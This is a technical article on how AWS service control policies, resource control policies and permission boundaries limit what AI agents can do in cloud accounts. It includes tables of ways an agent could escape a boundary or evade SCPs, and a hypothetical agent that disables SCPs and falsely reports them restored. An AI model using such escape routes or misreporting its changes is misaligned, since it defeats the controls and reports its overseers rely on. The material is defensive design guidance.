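# Organization-level cloud guardrails that limit AI agents whatever credentials they hold

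## How a cloud decides whether an agent's request goes through

Cloud guardrails are policies that an organization sets above the individual permissions in its cloud accounts to block certain actions no matter who attempts them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud each offer their own, and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across clusters of machines, has a comparable mechanism. Years before AI agents existed, administrators wrote guardrails to limit the damage from employees' mistakes, stolen passwords and faulty scripts. The same policies now apply to agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, in this case creating, changing and deleting cloud infrastructure.

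An agent has no standing of its own in a cloud. It acts with a credential, such as a secret key or a temporary token, and it can do whatever that credential permits, which is often more than anyone intended. The ordinary remedy is to correct the permissions. A guardrail works even where nobody has corrected them, because it limits what permissions can achieve and gives none itself. (In AI the same word also covers filters on the text that a model reads or writes, which are a different thing.)

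### One request, from credential to result

Suppose a company has asked an agent to cut its cloud bill, and the agent concludes that a database named "mydatabase" is idle and can be deleted. The sample request on AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* reference page is a single URL containing the action, the database's name, an instruction to skip the final snapshot, an access key identifier and a cryptographic signature. It doesn't include a reason for the deletion or indicate whether a person or a model wrote it. If AWS accepts the request, the database's status changes to "deleting" and nobody can cancel the operation. AWS also deletes the automated backups by default, but keeps manual snapshots. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, recovery might be possible for up to six days if the customer contacts support immediately.

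An agent's request to create, describe, change or delete a cloud resource goes to the control plane, the set of interfaces for managing resources. The data plane does the resource's work, such as answering queries about the records in a database. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane distributes the rules for moving them.

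The agent can send its request by several routes. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) built prototype agents for four of them: programming libraries, the command line, configuration files that describe the desired infrastructure, and clicks in a web portal. All four end in calls to the same cloud interfaces, which the paper compares to an operating system's system calls. A newer route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard for connecting AI tools to data sources. It lets an agent discover a server's tools and call them with structured inputs. In May 2026 AWS (2026) made its own managed MCP server generally available, with a single tool that can call any AWS interface. AWS counts more than 15,000 of these interfaces in a post on permissions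 for MCP servers. In the post's model, the MCP server authenticates the request, marks it as having come through MCP and forwards it under the caller's existing credentials. The database service that receives the request then checks permissions, as it would for a command that a person typed. A guardrail on the underlying call can therefore cover an agent even if nobody has inventoried its tools.

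When a request arrives, AWS first matches its credential to a principal, the identity to which it attributes the request. A principal may be a role or a user with long-term keys. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with permissions but no password or keys of its own. (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system.) A trust policy on the role lists who may assume it. Anyone who assumes the role receives temporary credentials for a session and acts with the role's permissions instead of their own until the session ends. If a developer has assumed an administrator role and starts an agent in the same environment, AWS attributes the agent's calls to that role session, so the basic permission check can't distinguish them from the developer's own.

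AWS then gathers information about the request. AWS's *How IAM works* lists the action, the resource, the principal and its policies, environment data such as the network address and time, and resource data such as tags. Policies can test many of these facts using what AWS calls condition keys. A rule can therefore forbid deletion everywhere, only in one region, or only for resources tagged "production".

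Which policies apply depends partly on which account the database is in. An AWS account is a container for resources, with its own users and roles. An organization arranges accounts in a tree, whose branches, called organizational units (OUs), hold accounts that should share the same rules. According to the AWS Organizations glossary, the management account creates the organization and can attach policies to the whole tree, a branch or a single account. All the others are member accounts. The nearest equivalents to an account are a subscription on Azure and a project on Google Cloud. The person who administers a member account does not ordinarily control the policies set above it in the tree, and neither does an agent using that person's role.

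### Grants, guardrails and denies

Clouds use default deny, which means an ordinary request fails if there is no policy at all. A grant is a policy that gives a principal permission to do something. An explicit deny is a statement that forbids an action and overrides every grant of it. In general, a request succeeds only if some grant allows it, every applicable guardrail permits it and no explicit deny matches it.

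The rule has a compact form in set notation. Let G be all the actions that a principal's grants cover between them, let P₁ to Pₙ be the actions that each applicable guardrail permits, and let D be the actions that any explicit deny forbids. Then

permitted actions = (G ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ) − D

Adding grants can only enlarge the set of granted actions (G), and it cannot restore an action removed by the set of denied actions (D). Each added guardrail can only shrink the set of actions that are finally allowed. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the same structure, in which AWS takes the union of the grants attached to an identity and those attached to a resource, and intersects that union with the organization's policies.

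A guardrail can block an action by explicitly denying it or by leaving it off a list of permitted actions. AWS calls a refusal for lack of any permission an implicit deny. Its enforcement code first checks all applicable policies for an explicit deny and refuses the request if it finds one (AWS, 2025). If it finds none, it checks whether each layer allows the request.

The formula is a simplification. A request from one account to a resource in another needs a grant on both sides, while the root user, the login that comes with each AWS account, needs no grant in its own account. A permission boundary, the policy that caps a single AWS user or role, does not limit some grants attached directly to a resource. Azure's resource locks and Kubernetes's admission controllers are separate checks that can likewise block a request that has all the permission it needs.

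Suppose the company keeps its production databases in member accounts under one organizational unit and attaches a service control policy (SCP) to that unit. An SCP is an AWS organization policy that limits what principals in member accounts can do. This one explicitly denies DeleteDBInstance and permits everything else. Later, while troubleshooting an unrelated permission error, an engineer gives the agent's role AdministratorAccess, AWS's ready-made policy allowing every action on every resource, and then forgets about it.

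| Grant on the agent's role | SCP denies DeleteDBInstance? | Request to delete the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access | No | Fails: no grant covers deletion |
| AdministratorAccess, by mistake | No | Succeeds |
| AdministratorAccess, by mistake | Yes | Fails: explicit deny |
| Read-only access | Yes | Fails: explicit deny |

The SCP blocks this action even when the grant is mistaken, so the database's safety no longer depends on the grant being right. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that if a policy anywhere above the account blocks a permission, a user in that account cannot exercise it, even with AdministratorAccess attached.

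The mistake is harmless only for that action. The agent's role can still do everything the SCP doesn't block, which may include deleting the snapshots from which the company would restore the database. If the agent has a database login, it may also be able to reach the data through queries. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* warns of the same gap in Azure, where a lock against deleting a database does not stop anyone from deleting its contents that way. Guardrails can block some data plane requests, though. AWS classifies reading and writing files in S3, its storage service, as data plane work, but those requests pass through IAM, so an SCP can forbid them.

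A blocked agent receives an error message. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, most such messages identify the principal, the action and the type of policy responsible. If a service control policy (SCP) contains the deny, the message includes the phrase "with an explicit deny in a service control policy". If several types of policy block the same request, AWS reports only one of them. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* says that messages began to include the policy's identifier, though not its contents, in a rollout that started in early 2026. This applies when the caller belongs to the same account or organization as the policy. The message helps an administrator work out what happened, and an agent also uses it to decide what to do next. The agent may stop and report the refusal, or look for another call with the same effect. The SCP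 blocks the forbidden call however often the agent repeats it, but does not block a substitute that the policy's author did not think of.

### What changes when the caller is an agent

None of these controls are new, but a company has reason to use more of them for agents than for staff, partly because of whose credentials agents use. In guidance on agents' access through MCP, AWS notes that a coding assistant on a developer's machine uses credentials the developer chooses from the local environment. Without further controls, these are often for a personal administrator role, a shared development role or even a production role. Such roles are broad because their designers relied on a person to judge what to delete and when. An agent gets the same permissions without that person's judgment, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds.

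The other part is that agents choose their actions at run time. A reviewer can read a conventional program's source code, list every cloud call in it and grant only those calls. An agent's code shows which tools it has, but not which ones it will use or on what. AWS describes several ways this can go wrong. An agent assigned to clear temporary files may hallucinate that production data is temporary and delete it. Prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads, may cause a database query tool to write or delete records. Through faulty reasoning, an agent looking for savings may decide that frequently used data is unused. A tool that somebody has tampered with can also do harm even if the model makes no mistake, because the tool runs with the agent's credentials.

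These examples are hypothetical, and there is no estimate of how often such things happen. AWS draws a design principle from them: "Assume all granted permissions could be used." If an agent has permission to delete storage objects and a tool that can make the call, its owner should plan as though it may delete any object it can reach. Whoever writes the policy should therefore consider how much damage the agent could do outside its intended task, as well as what the task requires.

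On its own, the principle is an argument for narrower grants, and AWS recommends those first. A company that writes its own agent can narrow them considerably, since its code can request temporary credentials for each tool with only the permissions that tool needs. Off-the-shelf coding assistants don't offer this option. The developer picks a role in a configuration file before the agent starts, and a narrow role doesn't help if the developer picks a different one. Grants also tend to grow, as people add permissions for new tools and leave the old ones in place. SCPs and permission boundaries don't rely on the developer's cooperation in the same way. An SCP applies to whichever role the developer selects in the accounts it covers, and a permission boundary applies to any role the security team has attached one to.

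### Three senses of "regardless of credentials"

Descriptions of guardrails often promise that a rule holds whatever credentials the agent has. That can mean three rather different things.

In the strictest sense, the rule binds every principal within the policy's reach. The SCP in the database example is a universal rule of this kind, which stops the agent, the developer, the account's administrator and the account's root user. AWS exempts the management account from SCPs, along with service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use for their work. Under a universal rule, nobody in the covered accounts can do the forbidden thing, even for a good reason. If a production database has to be deleted, someone with authority over the organization's policies must first change the rule or move the account out of its scope.

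Many organizations would find that too rigid, and write a rule that binds every principal except a named one, such as a role for emergencies or for the deployment system. On AWS the usual tool is a condition on the principal's identifier. An AWS support article uses this condition in an SCP that denies all use of S3 to accounts' root users only. Reversing the comparison makes the deny cover everyone except the principal it names. The rule then depends on controlling who can act as that principal. If an engineer can assume the emergency role, an agent on the engineer's laptop may be able to assume it too, and the guardrail would then not apply to the agent.

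An agent-only rule is the most convenient kind of guardrail for staff, but it has the weakest reach. It applies only to principals or requests marked as having an agent behind them. The mark may be a tag on the role or session, or the condition key that AWS's managed MCP servers add to every call they forward. Under such a rule, a developer can delete a storage object by hand, but the developer's agent can't delete it through MCP with the same credential. However, most coding agents can also run shell commands. If the agent runs the equivalent command in a shell, the request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and without the MCP mark, so a rule based on that mark does not apply.

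## Service and resource control policies across an AWS organization

A service control policy (SCP) is a document in JSON, a text format for structured data, that an administrator attaches to a point in the organization's tree. AWS calls the top of the tree the root, which has nothing to do with the root user of an account. Beneath the root there can be up to five levels of organizational units (OUs), and then come the accounts. An SCP attached to any of these nodes applies to all the member accounts from that node down. The one that protected the database in the earlier example could be as short as this:

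```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The prefix "rds" stands for Amazon's Relational Database Service, and the asterisk means every resource. An SCP can also contain Allow statements. AWS's *SCP syntax* describes SCPs as filters, so an Allow statement lets through a permission that has already been granted elsewhere. Companies that use AWS Organizations only to combine their bills can't use SCPs until they turn on all its features.

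### An allow at every level, a deny at any level

According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, every node on the path from the root to the account, including the account itself, must have an SCP that allows an action, and an SCP at any node can deny it. A security team can therefore set a deny at the root without checking what administrators have attached further down, because no Allow below can override it.

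Under this rule, every request would fail in an organization with no policies, so when an administrator enables SCPs, AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess to the root, every OU and every account. It does the same for nodes created later. The policy's single statement allows all actions on all resources. Administrators can create a deny list by leaving FullAWSAccess in place and adding SCPs that deny particular actions. They can also create an allow list by replacing FullAWSAccess at one or more nodes with a policy that names only the permitted services.

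SCPs at the same node combine differently from SCPs at different nodes. Number the nodes on the path from 0 (the root) to n (the account). Let Aᵢ be all the actions that the SCPs at node i allow between them, and Dᵢ all the actions that they deny. The actions that get through the SCPs are then

S = (A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) − (D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

SCPs permit an action only if at least one policy at every level, from the root down to the account, allows it. In one of AWS's scenarios, the root has two SCPs in place of the default. One allows IAM and EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, and the other allows S3 and the monitoring service CloudWatch. The OUs below still have FullAWSAccess, but their accounts can use only those four services. In another scenario, the root denies S3 and an OU allows only S3, so the account below can't use any services.

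An allow list restricts nothing if an administrator leaves FullAWSAccess attached to the same node, because the two policies together still allow everything.

The opposite mistake is to remove FullAWSAccess from a node without a replacement. Aᵢ is then empty, and so is S for every account underneath. AWS partly guards against this by requiring every node to keep at least one SCP. As AWS's *detach-policy* explains, an administrator has to attach the replacement before removing the default. However, the remaining policy doesn't have to allow anything. Towards the Cloud, an AWS consultant's guide, describes someone who detaches FullAWSAccess from an OU to "tighten" it and leaves only a Deny policy. Every call from every account in that OU then fails immediately, which stops the company's own applications as well as agents until somebody in the management account attaches an Allow again.

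What a principal can finally do within its own account is

effective permissions = S ∩ R ∩ G

where G is everything its grants cover, less anything those same policies explicitly deny, and R is what resource control policies permit. (If an organization has no resource control policies, R is everything.) After its search for explicit denies, AWS checks resource control policies and SCPs before it looks at any grant, and a missing Allow in either ends the evaluation. No grant can therefore get round a missing Allow in an SCP, as some can with a permission boundary.

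### Four requests from one agent

Suppose the company from the earlier example has two policies at its root: FullAWSAccess and KeepAccounts, which denies leaving the organization and closing an account. The production OU has FullAWSAccess and ProtectDatabases, the database policy shown above. In the account that runs the company's web shop, the administrator has replaced FullAWSAccess with ShopServices, an allow list of EC2, RDS, S3 and CloudWatch. The agent works in this account through a role with AdministratorAccess and makes four requests.

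| Request | Root | Production OU | Account | Result | Policy that settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the databases | Allow | Allow | Allow | Succeeds | AdministratorAccess, which supplies the grant |
| Delete a database | Allow | Deny | Allow | Fails | ProtectDatabases |
| Take the account out of the organization | Deny | Allow | No allow | Fails | KeepAccounts |
| Create a function in Lambda, AWS's service for running code without servers | Allow | Allow | No allow | Fails | ShopServices, by omission |

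When the agent tries to delete the database, ShopServices allows every RDS action and AdministratorAccess grants every action, but neither can override the deny in the OU. The attempt to leave the organization fails both because KeepAccounts denies it and because ShopServices doesn't include it. AWS checks for explicit denies first, so KeepAccounts blocks the request, but the request would still fail without KeepAccounts.

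The Lambda request fails because the account's allow list leaves Lambda out, not because a policy denies it. The error message therefore differs from the one for the deletion. According to Towards the Cloud, it includes the words "because no service control policy allows" the action. An administrator can permit Lambda by adding it to ShopServices, but no addition to any policy will permit the deletion.

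The agent's attempt to leave the organization is the most serious of the four, because none of the organization's SCPs apply to an account once it leaves. AWS now attaches a policy like KeepAccounts to the root of any organization created in the AWS web console after July 10, 2026. Older organizations and those created through the command line or in code don't get it automatically.

The day after that change, a writer at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod tried the policy on an existing organization, as described in *I Tried Applying to an Existing Organization the Equivalent of the Leave-Prevention* (2026). The writer attached the SCP to the root, assumed a role in a member account with permissions equivalent to AdministratorAccess, and ran the command to leave. AWS refused with a generic permission error that named no policy, so the writer inferred that the SCP was the cause because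 the role's permissions were so broad. The inference is sound, but the test was a single call and didn't cover closing an account. Towards the Cloud advises against testing this way, because the account may actually leave if the SCP isn't attached where the tester thinks it is.

### What SCPs do not reach

SCPs do not apply to the management account, although administrators create and attach them there. An agent with an administrator role in that account can delete any database in it and detach the SCPs that protect all the other accounts. Companies can limit the damage by using the management account only to administer the organization. AWS's *Org Management account* also recommends multi-factor authentication for all its users and regular reviews of who has access. The exemption lets an administrator in the management account repair a faulty SCP that has locked everyone out of the member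 accounts.

The exemption depends on the account the principal belongs to, not the person or program using it. If an administrator in the management account assumes a role in a member account, AWS treats the resulting session as a principal of the member account, and SCPs apply. An agent that starts in the management account is also subject to SCPs while it uses a member account role, but it can escape them by switching back to its original credential.

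Some companies delegate some management of their AWS organization to a member account, which AWS calls a delegated administrator. SCPs apply fully to these accounts, but an agent in one may still be able to change SCPs if the management account has delegated that power. These accounts therefore need nearly as much care as the management account.

The exemption for service-linked roles prevents a badly written SCP from breaking AWS's own services, but it also lets an AWS service use its service-linked role to delete a resource even when the SCP denies that deletion. An agent that can configure the service may therefore be able to cause the deletion indirectly. To prevent this, the SCP would also have to deny the configuration call.

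AWS also lists a few tasks that SCPs can't restrict:

- signing up for the Enterprise support plan as the root user
- providing "trusted signer" functionality for private content on CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network
- setting up reverse DNS (the lookup from a network address to a name) as the root user, for EC2 machines and for email servers on the hosting service Lightsail
- some tasks on Alexa Top Sites, Alexa Web Information Service, Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Amazon Product Marketing API

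None of these offers an obvious way to destroy infrastructure. Access by principals from outside the organization is a much larger gap. The owner of an S3 bucket (a container for stored files) can attach a policy that grants access to users in an AWS account outside the organization. The SCPs on the owner's account don't apply to those users, because SCPs limit the principals in the accounts they cover, not the resources. A contractor's agent working from the contractor's own account could therefore delete files in the bucket if the bucket policy allows it, even when an SCP forbids every employee to do so.

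### Switching SCPs off

AWS's *Disabling a policy type* explains that an administrator in the management account, or in a suitably authorized delegated administrator account, can disable SCPs for the whole organization. In the web console, the administrator has to type "disable" to confirm, while on the command line a single call is enough. AWS then detaches every SCP from every node. It keeps the policies but no record of where they were attached. If the administrator enables SCPs again, each node gets only FullAWSAccess, and somebody has to reattach the other policies by hand or with a script.

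An agent with broad permissions in the management account could plausibly cause this by accident. While troubleshooting a permission error, it might disable SCPs to see whether they are the cause, then enable them again and report that it has restored the original setting. The console would show SCPs as enabled, but none of the company's own rules would be in force.

It is therefore worth denying every agent permission to call DisablePolicyType. A company should also keep a list of attachments outside AWS Organizations, for example in the code that deploys its policies. Even with that list, restoring 1,000 attachments would take about eight minutes, because AWS limits the call that attaches policies to two a second, with a burst of three.

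Detaching a single service control policy (SCP) immediately changes the permissions of users and roles in every account it covered. Neither the agent nor anyone else needs to sign in again.

### Resource control policies and callers from outside

AWS (2024) introduced resource control policies (RCPs) in November 2024 to restrict outside principals. An RCP attaches to the same organization tree as an SCP, but it limits what anyone can do to the resources in the accounts it covers. AWS gives the example of an RCP that blocks principals outside the organization from accessing its S3 buckets, whatever the bucket policies grant. With that RCP in place, the contractor's agent could not delete the files even though the bucket's owner had given it permission.

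Which policies apply to a request depends on where the caller and the resource are:

| Caller | Resource | SCPs apply? | RCPs apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a member account | In a member account | Yes | Yes |
| In a member account | Outside the organization | Yes | No |
| Outside the organization | In a member account | No | Yes |

RCPs also apply to insiders, including account root users. A company that wants to stop anyone from deleting files in its backup buckets can therefore use one RCP to cover employees, contractors and their agents.

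RCPs can also block requests from other accounts in the organization that an SCP misses. Suppose a company has a development account outside the production OU, and the policy on a production bucket lets a role in the development account delete files. The company attaches an SCP to the production OU that denies such deletions. An agent using the development role can still delete the files, because AWS applies the SCPs of the caller's account, not the bucket owner's. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS evaluates a cross-account request in both accounts and allows it only if both evaluations do. The production account's evaluation includes RCPs on the bucket, so an RCP on the production OU that denies the deletions would stop the agent. The company could also attach the SCP to the root, where it would cover the development account too. If the agent instead assumed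 a role in the production account, it would be a production principal, and the original SCP would block the deletions.

Resource control policies (RCPs) are simpler to evaluate than service control policies (SCPs). According to AWS's *RCP evaluation*, when an administrator enables RCPs, AWS attaches a policy called RCPFullAWSAccess to every node, and nobody can detach it. Every node therefore always has an Allow, so administrators can't cause a total lockout as they can by removing the FullAWSAccess SCP. They restrict access by adding Deny statements, and a Deny at any node applies to the resources in all the accounts below it.

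The usual rule against outsiders denies a request unless the caller's organization ID (condition key aws:PrincipalOrgID) matches the company's own. By itself, this rule also blocks AWS services such as CloudTrail, which records calls to AWS and has no organization ID when it writes its logs to a bucket. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a guide from the security vendor Native, corrects this with the standard exception for AWS services acting on behalf of an account in the same organization.

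The test depends on the principal, not on where the agent runs. If the contractor's agent runs on the contractor's servers but uses a credential for one of the company's own roles, AWS treats it as an insider. The company's SCPs then apply to the agent, but the RCP against outsiders has no effect on it.

RCPs still cover only some AWS services. They began with five: S3, the message queue SQS, the Key Management Service (KMS) for encryption keys, Secrets Manager for passwords and similar data, and the Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials. AWS (2026) added the database service DynamoDB in February 2026. In August Native counted 44 entries on AWS's list, and by October AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* had 62. Services still missing include EC2, RDS, Lambda, the notification service SNS and Bedrock, which gives access to AI models. If the owner of a Lambda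 function lets outsiders call it, no RCP can block them. RCPs that name particular services also need updating as the list grows, since a rule about S3 doesn't apply to DynamoDB until someone adds a statement for it.

RCPs do not cover RDS, but outsiders cannot manage the company's database directly, because RDS has no resource policies through which an owner could let them. To delete the database, an outsider would first have to assume a role in its account, and the account's SCPs would then apply. The company can also use an RCP to stop outsiders from assuming roles, because RCPs cover STS.

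RCPs also have exemptions, some of them the same as those of SCPs. They don't protect resources in the management account or restrict service-linked roles. They also don't apply to the encryption keys that AWS services create and manage for a customer, or to kms:RetireGrant, a call that ends a delegated permission to use a key. They do cover delegated administrator accounts. As with SCPs, disabling the policy type detaches the company's RCPs from the whole tree.

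Declarative policies, a third kind of organization policy, reach further than service control policies (SCPs) or resource control policies for some settings. A declarative policy fixes how a service is configured, for example so that nobody can make snapshots of virtual disks public. The service itself enforces the setting, and AWS lists declarative policies as affecting the management account too. They cannot replace SCPs because each covers only the settings AWS supports.

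### Policy language and size limits

Until September 2025, Allow statements in SCPs were much cruder than Deny statements. They could name actions, but they could not include conditions or pick out individual resources. AWS (2025) removed those restrictions. Allow statements can now test condition keys, name particular resources and use NotAction, which covers every action except those listed. Both kinds of statement can use NotResource, which does the same for resources, and can place a wildcard anywhere in an action's name. (One passage in AWS's syntax guide still has the old rule that an Allow must cover all resources.)

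SCPs still can't contain a Principal element, which names whom a statement applies to, so an exemption for an emergency role has to be written as a condition. RCPs do have a Principal element, but according to AWS's *RCP syntax*, they can't use NotPrincipal or NotAction.

More expressive Allow statements also make mistakes easier. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* recommends one broad Allow and several narrow Denies, because a second Allow at the same node can permit actions the first was meant to exclude, while each Deny works independently of every other statement. In the extreme case, a conditional Allow next to FullAWSAccess restricts nothing.

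A policy can list what it denies or what it exempts, and that choice determines how it treats anything added later. In AWS's Bedrock example, an older style of SCP denied three families of AI models by name, so any new family was available until someone updated the policy. With NotResource, the SCP can deny every model except Amazon's own, which blocks new models from other companies from the start. Wildcards also cover later additions, so if AWS adds an action whose name matches an existing pattern, a Deny blocks it immediately, while an Allow permits it before anyone has considered it.

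AWS (2026) doubled both the size of an SCP and the number that a node can have in May. The current limits, none of which a customer can raise, are these:

| | SCPs | RCPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum size of one policy | 10,240 characters | 5,120 characters |
| Maximum attached to one node | 10 | 5, including RCPFullAWSAccess |
| Maximum in one organization | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Inherited policies don't count toward a node's limit. An account at the bottom of the deepest possible tree has seven nodes on its path: the root, five OUs and the account itself. Up to 70 SCPs can apply to it, or 63 if each node uses one place for FullAWSAccess. Up to 28 of the company's own RCPs can also apply. A company is unlikely to run out of room for rules about a few destructive actions, but long lists of exceptions can fill a single policy. Spaces and line breaks count toward a policy's size limit if the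 company uploads it through the command line or a script, but the web console removes them before saving.

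## Permission boundaries and session policies on a single role

A service control policy (SCP) covers whole accounts, so it has to suit everyone who works in them. A company can use a permission boundary, which applies to a single user or role, to restrict an agent's role without affecting its engineers' roles. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines a boundary as the maximum permissions that a user's or role's own policies can grant. Like an SCP, a boundary grants no permissions itself.

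A request must get past the boundary as well as the organization's policies. If B is everything the boundary allows, less anything it denies, the earlier formula becomes

effective permissions = S ∩ R ∩ B ∩ G

where S and R are what SCPs and resource control policies permit and G is what the grants cover.

### AdministratorAccess under a boundary

Suppose the company has another agent, which switches off idle test servers in a development account. The SCPs there allow everything except leaving the organization and closing the account. The agent's role has a grant to list and stop EC2 machines and to read metrics from CloudWatch. The security team has also set this boundary, called AgentBoundary, on the role:

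```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ThreeServices",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["ec2:*", "s3:*", "cloudwatch:*"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

A developer who is trying to fix a permission error then attaches AdministratorAccess to the role and leaves it there.

| Request | Original grant | AdministratorAccess, no boundary | AdministratorAccess with AgentBoundary |
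| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a test server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete a file in S3 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete a database snapshot | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Create an IAM user | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

The boundary keeps the agent out of the database service and IAM. It doesn't protect the files in S3, because it allows every S3 action and the mistaken grant now supplies the permission. A boundary that allows whole services therefore limits which services an agent can damage, but not how much damage it can do within them. To protect the files, the security team would have to allow only specific S3 actions or add a Deny statement for deletions.

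Some companies deliberately combine AdministratorAccess with a boundary. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* includes a template for a role that CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-building service, uses on developers' behalf. The role has AdministratorAccess, but its boundary allows only five services and some management of other roles. Since AdministratorAccess covers everything, the role's effective permissions are exactly those in the boundary.

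A boundary is easier to leave out than an SCP, because somebody has to set it on each role, whereas an SCP applies to a new role as soon as the role exists. A role can have only one boundary, with a maximum of 6,144 characters according to AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*. Service-linked roles can't have one.

A boundary is also easier to remove, because it is set inside the account, where anyone with enough IAM permissions can change it. AWS's *DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary* warns that removing a boundary might let anyone who assumes the role use every permission granted to it. The test-server agent can't remove its own boundary, because AgentBoundary allows no IAM actions.

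### Letting an agent create roles

Some agents need access to IAM. An agent that deploys software may have to create a role for each new program so that the program can read its files or write its logs. If the agent could create any role, it could create an administrator role and assume it. AWS's solution is to let a delegate, such as this agent, create roles only if each one carries a specified permissions boundary.

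For an agent, the company can add these three statements to AgentBoundary and use that same policy as the boundary for the agent's role and for every role the agent creates:

```json
[
  {
    "Sid": "ManageRolesOnlyWithBoundary",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "iam:CreateRole",
      "iam:PutRolePolicy",
      "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
      "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/app/*",
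    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary"
      }
    }
  },
  {
    "Sid": "KeepBoundaryAttached",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
    "Resource": "*"
  },
  {
    "Sid": "KeepBoundaryUnchanged",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion",
      "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
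      "iam:DeletePolicyVersion",
      "iam:DeletePolicy"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary"
  }
]
```

The strings starting with "arn" are AWS resource identifiers, and "role/app/*" means any role under the path "app". The agent still needs a policy that grants it the IAM calls, because the boundary doesn't grant any permissions.

AWS illustrates the condition with an employee called Zhang, who may create users only with a specified boundary. AWS refuses Zhang's first request, which has no boundary, and accepts it once Zhang adds the right one. The new user, Nikhil, is granted full access to IAM but can do little there beyond changing a password, because the boundary excludes the rest. An agent would likewise have to set the required boundary on any role it created. Even if it attached AdministratorAccess to that role, AgentBoundary would still limit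 what the role could do.

Each part of the pattern blocks a different way for the agent to escape the boundary. For each missing part, the table assumes that the agent's grants cover all of IAM and that nothing else in the boundary blocks the call.

| Missing part | What the agent could do |
| --- | --- |
| The condition on creating roles | Create an administrator role with no boundary and a trust policy that lets the agent assume it |
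| The condition on attaching or writing grants | Give AdministratorAccess to an existing role that has no boundary |
| The condition on setting boundaries | Replace AgentBoundary on a role with a policy that allows everything |
| KeepBoundaryAttached | Remove the boundary from its own role |
| KeepBoundaryUnchanged | Publish a new version of AgentBoundary that allows everything, which would free every role that carries it |

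As written, the two Deny statements are only a precaution, because AgentBoundary doesn't allow those calls anyway. AWS's CloudFormation template has no such denies and blocks the calls by not allowing them. The denies become necessary when somebody widens the boundary, for example to let the agent edit other policies. Zhang's boundary allows some policy management, so it needs the denies.

Where the company puts the statements also matters. AWS's sample in *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* puts them in the developer's ordinary grant. This fails if someone adds AdministratorAccess, because grants add up and AdministratorAccess allows role creation with no condition. The sample's denies would still apply, but they don't cover the call that replaces one boundary with another. Barking Iguana, a personal blog that applies the same pattern to a deployment pipeline, adds that the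 pipeline must not be able to edit the delegation policy either. Putting the statements in the boundary on the agent's own role solves both problems. AWS advises against boundaries on developers themselves, because developers do so many things that the policy may reach its size limit. An agent with a narrower job is less likely to reach it.

Even with a complete set of statements, the agent effectively has more access than its own grants give it. In AWS's example, Zhang has no access to S3 but can create a user who does, and AWS concludes that the administrator "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3". An agent that can create roles and choose their grants should likewise count as having everything the new roles' boundary allows. This is a good reason to use the same boundary for the agent and the roles it creates, because a looser one on the new roles would let the agent bypass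 its own.

The agent may also be able to take over existing principals. Zhang can reset passwords and create access keys for every user except the administrator who set up the scheme. If the company had another administrator without a boundary, Zhang could create an access key for that person's user and use its permissions. AWS's CloudFormation template has a similar weakness because it allows changes to the trust policy of any role under "app/", whether or not the role has the boundary. If an administrator puts a powerful role there by mistake, the agent can gain access to it. A boundary applies only to the role it is attached to, so when the agent uses another role, only that role's boundary applies.

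### Grants that bypass the boundary

If the policy on a resource, such as an S3 bucket or a stored secret, grants access to a user or a role session in the same account, the grant works even if the principal's permissions boundary doesn't allow the action. An explicit deny in the boundary still blocks the action.

AWS's example again involves Nikhil, whose boundary is meant to block access to both a bucket of logs and Secrets Manager. It explicitly denies access to the bucket but doesn't mention Secrets Manager. Because of the explicit deny, Nikhil can't add files to the bucket even if someone changes the bucket's policy to allow it. But Nikhil can read a secret if someone changes that secret's policy to allow it.

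For roles, the outcome depends on how the resource's policy identifies the caller, as AWS sets out in its account of the evaluation order:

| Whom the resource's policy names | Does a missing Allow in the boundary block the request? |
| --- | --- |
| A user | No |
| A role | Yes |
| One session of a role | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that the caller is a given role | No |

An agent that has assumed a role makes its requests as a session of that role, so a bucket policy that names the session bypasses the permissions boundary. The boundary still limits access granted by a policy that names the role. The last row is easier to overlook because two bucket policies can admit the same role and look equivalent to a reviewer, even though the boundary limits only the one that names the role directly.

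If H is everything that such direct grants cover, and D is everything that any applicable policy explicitly denies, then for requests within one account

permitted actions = (S ∩ R ∩ ((G ∩ B) ∪ H)) − D

No grant can override S or R. If nobody else in the account needs Secrets Manager, a company can therefore keep an agent away from its secrets by leaving the service out of what the account's SCPs allow. Otherwise, it should add an explicit deny to the permissions boundary.

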